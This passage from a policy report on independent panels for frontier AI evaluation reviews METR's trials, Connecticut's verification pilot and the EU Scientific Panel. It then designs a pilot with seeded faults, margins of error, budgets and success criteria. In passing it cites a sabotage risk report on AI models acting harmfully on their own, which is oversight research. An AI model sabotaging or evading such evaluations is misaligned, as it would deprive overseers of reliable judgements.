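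A panel that voted only on whether the risk was low would have missed the most important part of the October review, and readers might have taken a "yes" as approval of Anthropic's safeguards. Why the risk is low also affects how long the conclusion holds. If it is low because the models are weak, a more capable model could raise it, whereas a safeguard that works well might also control the next model. Panels should therefore vote separately on whether a claim is true and whether the developer's evidence supports it.

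Besides Anthropic's right of veto, timing limited the review, which appeared on 20 October, three months after the date to which Anthropic's assessment applied.

### Connecticut's pilot

The most detailed official pilot is in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as House Bill 5222. The bill repealed and replaced an earlier version of the pilot in SB 5, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

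The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations to check whether AI models follow best practices for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. The pilot covers much more than frontier AI. The section takes effect on 1 October 2027 and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031, so there are no results yet.

The organisations can suspend or withdraw their verification, and must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a major change. Section 47 gives them no power to make a developer cooperate or to stop a release. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the pilot as voluntary.

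Under the Act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom also writes, however, that the state will set the safety outcomes, and Kalkar and colleagues refer to state-set standards. With applicants proposing their own definitions, one organisation might accept harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests and another 5%. Unless the department insists on similar limits, developers could choose the more lenient organisation, and two verdicts on the same model could differ even if both organisations had measured it perfectly.

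Verification has limited value in court. A developer can use it as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by a model, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. It is not admissible in enforcement actions by the attorney general or a state agency. According to the Office of Legislative Research's interpretation, developers lose even this limited use if they acted recklessly, misled the verifying organisation about something important or failed to make a correction it required. This is much weaker than immunity from lawsuits, so developers may have little legal reason to volunteer.

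The organisations have more at stake, because the department can withdraw an organisation's approval if a model it verified causes harm that the verification was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious fault in its methods. This gives them a reason to be careful, although a rare harm might not happen before the pilot ends.

The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, only 15 months after it starts. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will develop the evaluation methods and report to legislators a month later. By then, the department will need to have taken applications and approved organisations, and those organisations will need to have found developers and assessed their models. The first evaluation may therefore show more about who joined the pilot than about whether it improved safety. The Act lets the institute consider participation, effects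 on innovation and whether the pilot met its goals. The Act does not require two organisations to assess the same model, but the institute could recommend this.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* (2026). They will advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, including which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them. The AI Act requires the Commission to choose members for their expertise and their independence from AI providers.

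Article 90 of the Act also lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to act on an alert. METR's three trials had no comparable mechanism, because each depended on a developer's cooperation.

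The panel is closer to a pool of specialists than to the small panels described earlier. Sixty people could fill twelve panels of five, so the Commission could give the same case to several groups that did not communicate, although it has not announced such a plan. The appointments show that a public authority can recruit dozens of independent experts, but not how well those experts judge. The Brussels Times mentions no alerts or completed assessments.

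### Two panels on paper

Q16 PBC, a company with a stated public purpose, has called for volunteers to assess the state of AI capability worldwide every quarter. Panel members, who may not work for any of the companies under assessment, would answer structured questions. The organisers would combine the answers and publish the result for free. They planned a practice round for September 2026 and the first full cycle for 1 to 31 October, but the call is not evidence that the cycle took place.

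Members would spend perhaps a few hours each quarter, which is too little to examine a long evidence pack. A panel like this could still test the procedure with few resources. If Q16 randomly split its volunteers into two groups and kept them apart until both had answered, it would learn how often two panels reach the same judgement about the same public evidence.

The second plan is for a panel of AI models from different families to review safety evaluations for possible harm to the models under test. A public health researcher has applied for funding. The proposal starts from the fact that evaluators routinely do things to models that would need consent or ethical review if the subjects were people or animals, though people disagree about whether AI systems have interests that could be harmed. Asking each model for consent would not work, because many evaluations rely on deception and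 developers train models to comply with requests. The panel would instead represent the affected group, as community representatives sometimes do in medical research. It would publish its opinions, dissents and full transcripts, but could not stop an evaluation.

This proposal has a better research design than most better-funded work. The researcher would set the criteria for success in advance, begin with a calibration round of invented cases, and compare the panel with a panel of human ethicists and with the strongest single models. The comparison with single models is especially important because Kohli found that nine AI judges together did no better than the best one alone. But agreement with the ethicists would not prove the panel right, because nobody knows whether a particular evaluation wrongs a model.

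### Nobody has compared two panels

The last column of the table gives the main gap in this evidence.

| Trial | Position in December 2026 | Who judges | Second independent judgement of the same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Finished | One person | None |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Finished | Three people | None |
| METR's October review | Finished | Three authors | None known |
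| Connecticut's pilot | Starts in October 2027 | Up to five organisations | Not required |
| EU Scientific Panel | Members appointed | 60 experts | None announced |
| Q16's panel | Planned for October 2026 | Volunteers | Not in the plan |
| AI panel on model welfare | Seeking funding | AI models | Planned, by human ethicists |

The finished trials are good evidence that outsiders can carry out evaluations inside a frontier developer. METR's staff found weaknesses that were new to Anthropic, and in the OpenAI trial they published a 91-page report four weeks after agreeing the questions. But METR led all three trials, and the developers agreed to each one. Another organisation might have found different problems, and a less willing developer might have shown METR much less. None of the three trials appears to have used private ratings, a fixed rule for combining opinions, or cases with known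 answers, so they do not test the panel procedure.

Two earlier comparisons came close. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models acting harmfully on their own was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own staff, so readers could compare two judgements of the same case, but only one came from outside the company.

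There are also two accounts of the Hugging Face attack, one by OpenAI and one by METR and Redwood. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) before publication, but it states that their assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. Any agreement between the two reports may therefore come partly from shared work.

The records of that attack would suit a real comparison between evaluators. If OpenAI agreed, a second team with no connection to METR could receive the same transcripts and message board, answer the same seven questions, and see METR's report only after finishing its own.

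## What would a first pilot need?

A first pilot should test whether separate panels reach the same verdict on the same evidence and how often those verdicts are right, since the trials of 2026 tested neither. The design below is illustrative and draws on evidence about panels, auditors and pilot studies. No organisation has adopted it, and several of its numbers are assumptions that a real team would replace with its own.

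Three separately run bodies, each with five members, judge the same 60 cases over about nine months. No body learns what the others decided until all three have finished. Forty cases are real and 20 are seeded, ten with a planted fault and ten without. For each case, members answer one narrow question, such as whether a set of test records supports a developer's stated limit on harmful answers, using an evidence pack of about 30 pages. They rate the case privately, discuss it and rate it again, and a rule fixed in advance turns the second ratings into a verdict. The verdict either confirms the claim or does not, and "insufficient evidence" counts as not confirming it.

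A pilot of this size cannot show that panels make AI safer. *10 things to know about pilot studies* warns that pilots usually have too few observations to test hypotheses, although they are good for improving measurements and working out logistics. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) lists four things to examine in a pilot, all of which this design covers: how well people carried it out, early signs that it works, whether it is feasible, and whether it could grow.

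### How many cases are enough?

If two bodies agree on a share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error on that share is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 30 cases, 10 for 60 and 8 for 100. Going from 30 cases to 60 therefore narrows the margin by 4 points, while adding another 40 narrows it by only 2.

Adding a third body narrows the margin further, from 10 points to about 8 if pairs of bodies agree 80% of the time on average. On a yes-or-no verdict, three bodies either all agree, in which case all three pairs match, or split two to one, in which case only one pair does. If the bodies are unanimous on a share *u* of cases, the average agreement between pairs is therefore (1 + 2*u*)/3. An average of 80% means they are unanimous on 42 of the 60 cases.

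Two bodies could get the same margin by judging 90 cases, with the same total reading time. Three bodies are still the better choice because staff have to prepare only 60 evidence packs and the pilot can continue if one body drops out. When two bodies disagree, a third verdict also gives the organisers a hint about which one is unusual.

Five members per body is at the lower end of the range suggested earlier for a panel. Seven would add 40% to the hours, while three would leave most bodies without a chemist or a statistician. The organisers should recruit one pool of specialists and fill the bodies by lot, so that each has the same mix of skills. Letting three institutions each recruit their own body would be more like a real system of independent organisations, but nobody could tell whether the bodies disagreed by chance or because the institutions had recruited different kinds of people.

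### Why count cases instead of models?

The leading companies release a model about every two months on average, so two developers might release nine between them during the pilot. If each model counted as one observation, the margin of error on an 80% agreement rate would be 26 percentage points. But a single model can supply many cases, because its developer makes separate claims about chemical weapons, hacking, deception and how it monitors its staff's use of the model.

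But ten cases from one model carry less information than ten cases from ten models. If a developer keeps confusing records, for example, the bodies may disagree about all its cases for the same reason. The earlier formula for effective votes, adapted to cases, gives their effective number:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of cases per model and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same model. Suppose ρ is 0.1, an illustrative value that the pilot itself would help to estimate. If 60 cases come from three models, they are worth about 21 independent cases, and the margin for two bodies grows from 10 points to 17. If they come from 12 models with five cases each, they are worth about 43, and the margin is 12 points. For the average across three bodies, it is about 9.

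The pilot should therefore use at least 12 model versions. A willing developer could supply some, including older versions it no longer sells, and the rest could be open models that the organisers test themselves. Older and weaker models are acceptable because the pilot is testing the panels. To calculate the final margin, the organisers should resample whole models instead of single cases, so that the margin reflects this overlap.

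### How much time would members spend?

If 15 members each spend two hours on each of 60 cases, reading and first ratings take 1,800 hours. Discussion and second ratings take each member another hour a case, which adds 900 hours, and two days of training add 240. The total is 2,940 hours, or 196 hours per member, which is about 25 working days.

The first month would go to training and a few practice cases. The bodies would then judge ten cases a month for six months. This would take each member 30 hours a month, which is realistic for someone with another job. The last two months would be for finishing reports, investigating disagreements and analysing the results. Nine months is also a normal length for a pilot in medicine. For example, *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes* describes a trial of treatments for sudden hearing loss that sets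 aside nine months to recruit 81 patients from at least 36 centres before its organisers decide whether to continue.

Two hours per case is very little time for a safety judgement. The earlier cost estimate allowed two days per case, but at that rate each member would spend 120 days reading 60 cases. With the 1,800 reading hours available here, the bodies could judge only seven cases of that length, and the margin of error on their agreement would be about 30 points. Short cases are the only practical way to measure agreement, but good results on them would not prove that panels can judge a 186-page risk report, so the next stage would have to test that.

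### What should the panels compete against?

Bodies that agree with one another may still do no better than people who already evaluate AI. The pilot therefore needs comparison arms, which are other groups that work on the same cases with the same resources. Each body has five members who each spend three hours on each of the 60 cases, or 900 hours in total, so each human arm gets 900 hours too.

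In one arm, individual red-teamers would have 75 hours for each of the 12 model versions and would attack the models directly instead of reading packs. They would produce a list of failures, so the organisers could compare them with the panels only on the problems they find.

An existing evaluation organisation serves as another comparison group. It receives the same packs and questions as the new bodies but uses its own staff and methods, and it must not have produced any of the evidence. This comparison matters most because, if one experienced team catches as many planted faults as three new bodies, the money would be better spent on that team.

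The last arm is a panel of AI models. Because software can read a pack in seconds, this arm gets the same budget as the others instead of the same hours, about $112,500 if a day of human work costs $1,000. The panel would use five models from different developers, none of them the developer under review, and the organisers would also record how the best single model does alone. Confidential packs would have to go to open models run on the pilot's own computers.

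The AI arm may well do poorly, because the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack were often unreliable. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their outputs often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But those agents ran on a model from mid-2026 and had to search enormous archives, so newer models might do much better with 30 pages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking any automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample, which the pilot would supply.

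Another comparison requires no extra data. All 15 members will have rated every case privately before any discussion, so a computer can divide them into three groups of five in thousands of the 126,126 possible ways and calculate how often the groups would have agreed. If the real bodies agree less after discussion than these hypothetical ones do before it, discussion is probably leading each body to its own view, which creates the variance that adding members cannot remove.

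With 60 cases, only a large difference between the arms would be good evidence that one performs better. If a panel catches eight of ten planted faults and the evaluation organisation catches six, chance could easily explain the gap.

### How did comparable bodies begin?

The practical way to start a pilot is inside an existing organisation, as METR did. METR grew out of evaluation work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and the team announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, Business Standard reports. Other bodies began with guaranteed money or a law, which a pilot would not have. Meta's Oversight Board had a $130 million trust, and the 2002 law that created the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board also gave it compulsory fees.

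A nine-month pilot would need relationships with developers in place before it starts, because trust takes too long to build during the pilot. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six outside organisations that evaluated large-scale AI risks in September 2023. One of them, Apollo Research, had no publicly known partners at the time. In its 18-month update in December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) described expanding its partnerships with AISI and with developers including OpenAI.

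Gruetzemacher and colleagues also proposed steps for setting up an international consortium to evaluate AI risks. Its founders would ask for feedback, do further research, hold workshops, write a final proposal, raise money and then create the organisation. This order is sensible for a pilot too, because evaluators and developers can point out unworkable terms before anyone signs them. However, the consortium would have had AI developers as members. A pilot that judges developers should consult them but not let them help run it.

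### What must exist before the first case?

The pilot first needs a host. An existing university or non-profit could run it as a separate programme with a written charter and its own bank account. If the programme succeeded, it could become an independent organisation. The host must not have produced any of the evidence or have other business with the developers. A steering committee of about five people, none of them from the host, the funders or the developers, would have to approve any change to the rules.

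All the money should be in that account before the first case, under terms that prevent any developer from withdrawing its share. Kalkar and colleagues advise deciding in advance how a fund for evaluators will handle unused balances, refunds and insolvency. The simplest rule for a pilot is to spend leftover money on publishing the data and return the rest to the philanthropic donors.

The organisers also need at least one developer to sign terms for access and publication. A pilot could combine terms from two recent agreements in one contract. In its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce accepts no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Anthropic's agreement with METR limits redactions to narrow categories, such as details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR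 researchers employee-level access*.

The same contract must cover all three bodies. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for dictating different terms to each of its four assessors, who got very different amounts of time and access. If that happened in the pilot and the bodies disagreed, nobody could tell whether it was because of their members or because of what they had seen.

The pilot should try to sign one developer that already works closely with evaluators and one that does not, even if the second supplies only a few cases. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) recommends a mixture of sites for pilots in medicine, where researchers often start with enthusiastic hospitals close to home. Familiar partners make it easier to sort out contracts, but they can make the main trial look easier than it will be.

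Avery and colleagues also report that trials often fall behind because contracts and setup take longer than planned. They suggest a target rate for each centre instead of a total by a certain date. For the same reason, the pilot's nine months should begin only when the contracts are signed. The organisers should also record how long the negotiations took, since faster access is a supposed advantage of a standing body.

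The secretariat needs training before the members do. Each body needs its own facilitator, who must not discuss cases with the other two facilitators. Two editors prepare the packs and practise on real records. A statistician writes the analysis program before any results come in.

The organisers should publish the protocol before the first case, apart from anything that would reveal the seeded cases. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plan before testing, explain any later changes, and separate planned findings from those that came from further exploration. A US government pilot also needed a more detailed plan. The White House budget office redesigned its pilot on contractors' paperwork in 2016 after a recommendation from GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. The new version explained more fully how officials would judge the results, and included plans for analysing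 the data, consulting the people affected and applying the results more widely.

Finally, all 20 seeded cases must be ready. The safest source is an open model that the organisers have tested themselves, because they know the true result and can alter a copy of the records. The planted faults should vary in kind and difficulty. In one pack, harmful answers might be marked as harmless. In another, 50 tries at a request might be counted as one, and in a third, the reported tests might come from a different version of the model. Two outside experts should check that each fault can be found from the pack and that the packs meant to be sound have no faults.

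### What would it cost?

The budget below covers six months of preparation and the nine-month pilot. It assumes that members and the people in the comparison arms are paid $1,000 to $2,000 a day. The lower figure is the fee assumed in earlier sections, and the higher one allows for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The budget also assumes the equivalent of six full-time staff for 15 months, each at a full cost of $150,000 to $250,000 a year.

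| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Members' fees, including training for three reserves | $375,000 | $750,000 |
| Three comparison arms | $340,000 | $675,000 |
| Staff | $1,125,000 | $1,875,000 |
| Extra tests and seeded cases | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Computing | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Security, including background checks and a secure room | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal advice, insurance and the host's overheads | $150,000 | $350,000 |
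| Travel and a survey of readers | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Reserve of 20% | $490,000 | $990,000 |
| Total | $2.9 million | $5.9 million |

The upper figure for computing matches the free credits that OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The figures for security, legal work and extra tests are rough guesses, and suppliers' quotes should replace them. Even the high total is about 8% of the $71 million that METR raised in six months. One or two foundations could therefore pay for the pilot, although relying on a single donor would be risky.

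Members' fees make up only about 13% of the total, so paying members less would save little. The main risk to the budget is the cost of new evidence. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, and at that price new evidence for 12 model versions would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million, more than the rest of the pilot. The organisers therefore have to reuse tests that developers and evaluators have already run, and pay for new ones only to fill gaps or build seeded cases.

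A team with less money could start with two bodies and 30 cases, using open models and no comparison arms. Paying members to judge the cases would cost $112,500 to $225,000, and the team would not need a developer's permission. The margin of error on the agreement rate would be at least 14 percentage points, so the pilot could reveal a serious problem with the procedure but could not justify a permanent body.

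### How would anyone know whether it worked?

The organisers should set the measures of success before they see any results, because people who have worked on a project for a year can find a reason to call almost any result promising. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) give this advice for medical pilots in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design, conduct, analysis*. They also recommend that researchers justify each threshold and allow for the uncertainty of small samples.

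Many trials use a traffic-light system for this. Green means continue, amber means change something, and red means a major problem. In the hearing-loss trial, for example, a patient dropout rate below 5% is green, 5% to 10% is amber, and above 10% is red. The table applies this system to the panels. Figures for seeded cases are averages across the three bodies.

| Measure | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
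| Average agreement between pairs of bodies | 80% or more | 67% to 80% | Below 67% |
| Planted faults caught, out of 10 | 8 or more | 5 to 8 | 5 or fewer |
| Sound packs wrongly rejected, out of 10 | 1 or fewer | 1 to 4 | 4 or more |
| Serious problems that every comparison arm missed | 3 or more | 1 or 2 | None |
| Typical time from evidence pack to report | 30 working days or fewer | 31 to 43 | More than 43 |
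| Decisions that a report demonstrably changed | 3 or more | 1 or 2 | None |

The agreement thresholds come from the conference experiments. If the bodies confirm about half of the claims, they would agree on half of the cases by chance, so 67% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33 and 80% to a kappa of 0.6. The NeurIPS committees reached roughly the lower level, and a safety body that is no more consistent than they were should not decide close cases. If the bodies confirm far more or far fewer than half of the claims, the organisers should use the kappa values instead of the percentages.

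A gap between green and red makes a red result through bad luck less likely. If the bodies' true rate of agreement is exactly 80%, they have an even chance of an amber result but less than a 1% chance of a red one. The organisers should also publish agreement on the 40 real cases separately, because the seeded cases may be easier. With two bodies, the margin of error on those 40 cases is at least 12 percentage points.

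A body that decided the seeded cases by coin toss would, on average, catch five faults and reject five sound packs. A body that catches eight of the ten faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the estimates are very imprecise. Averaging across three bodies makes them somewhat more precise, but all three judge the same ten faults and will all look good if those faults happen to be easy.

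For the pilot to count problems that others missed, outside experts should check every reported problem without knowing which arm reported it. Otherwise a panel could improve its score by raising dozens of trivial objections. The time limit of 43 working days reflects how often companies release models. Thirty days gives a panel 20 days to reach its verdict and the developer 10 to correct factual errors.

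How people use the reports is the hardest measure to score fairly. Before the pilot, the organisers should find a few people who make relevant decisions, such as a developer's release committee, an official at a government institute and an insurer. Each would write down what they intend to do before reading the report, and what they actually did afterwards. A few hundred ordinary readers should also see a sample verdict and say what they think it means. If many of them conclude that the model is "safe", the wording is misleading, even if the panel's verdict was right.

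### When to expand, redesign or stop

Mellor and colleagues advise treating such criteria as guidelines and considering them together, though they mention a stricter alternative in which the worst result decides the outcome. The best approach is to be strict about accuracy and flexible about the other criteria. Slow reports can usually be fixed. But bodies that agree with one another while missing most of the planted faults would do more harm than good, because readers would trust their wrong verdicts.

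The steering committee should recommend expansion if agreement and both measures of accuracy are green and nothing else is red. It should recommend a redesign if a result is amber or red and the records suggest a fixable cause. For example, if the bodies disagreed mainly because they read one standard differently, the organisers could rewrite that standard and test the new wording on 20 fresh cases.

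Avery and colleagues give the example of an obesity surgery trial. Its organisers initially expected 60% of patients to be eligible and 30% of those to agree to take part. In the pilot phase, 74% were eligible but fewer than expected joined. The organisers lowered their recruitment targets, and the main trial went ahead.

The pilot should end without a follow-up if the bodies do no better than chance on the seeded cases, or if a redesigned version fails on the same measure. It should also end if the existing evaluation organisation matches the panels on accuracy and on problems found while costing much less. That result would be useful because it would give funders a reason to strengthen the evaluators they already have.

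Mellor and colleagues distinguish between whether people can do something and whether they will. The pilot might succeed but not continue because no developer would sign a longer contract. The committee should therefore report separately on whether the design worked and whether developers would keep using it, so that another group could take up a design that worked. It should also publish the results whatever they are, including the anonymous ratings and as much of the evidence as the contracts allow.

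Even a successful pilot should grow slowly. Governing's *Why So Many Clever Pilot Programs Flunk Out at Scale* reports that at least half of small social experiments fail when they expand, mainly because of cost. Its example is DARE, an American programme to keep children off drugs, which did well in a test with 1,777 children in Honolulu in the 1980s. It then reached 43 million over 24 years, at $600 million a year, without noticeably reducing drug abuse.

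The second stage for AI panels should use new members, at least one reluctant developer and a few full-length safety claims. The first 15 members will probably be unusually motivated, and the first developer unusually cooperative. The organisers should also work out what each case would cost a permanent body. The whole pilot would cost $49,000 to $99,000 per case, but much of that is for preparation and comparison arms that a permanent body would not need every year.

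### What could go wrong?

A developer might withdraw after an unfavourable verdict. The contract should let the bodies keep and judge evidence they have already received, and the organisers should announce the withdrawal. The organisers should also prepare ten spare cases from open models. If a developer had promised 20 cases and left after delivering ten, the spares would bring the total back to 60. Without the spares, the margin for two bodies would grow only from 10 points to 11, so losing the developer's non-public evidence would matter more than the wider margin.

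Members may leave for jobs in industry. Business Standard reports that METR's head, Beth Barnes, has said even her organisation struggles to hire enough researchers. Zvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion. If each of the 15 members has a 10% chance of leaving during the pilot, the chance that all of them stay is 21%. The organisers should therefore train three reserves with the scarcest skills, which would reduce the chance of losing more members than they can replace to about 6%. They could also hold back part of the flat fee until the last case. A member who starts job talks with a developer should stop judging cases immediately, but ratings from before the talks can stand.

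The model might change during the pilot. Each case should name one fixed version, and the pack should contain saved records, so that an update does not affect what the panel members read. Red-teamers need the model itself, so either the developer must keep the old version running for them until the pilot ends, or the red-teamers must use only open models. If the developer releases an important update, the organisers can make it a new case. They should mark the old verdict as out of date for anyone deciding whether to use the model, but still count it when measuring agreement.

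Members of different bodies may also discuss cases with each other, since the field is small and many of them will know one another. Each body should receive the monthly batch of ten cases in a different order, and after each batch members should confirm that they have not discussed the cases with anyone outside their body. Members who have already read another evaluator's opinion of a case should say so before rating it.

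Members may also learn to recognise the seeded cases and read them more carefully than the rest. At the end of each batch, the organisers should ask members to guess which cases were seeded. A third of all the cases are seeded, so about a third of the cases a member picks at random will be too. If members do much better than that, their accuracy on seeded cases probably overstates how well they judge real ones, and the organisers should say so next to the score.
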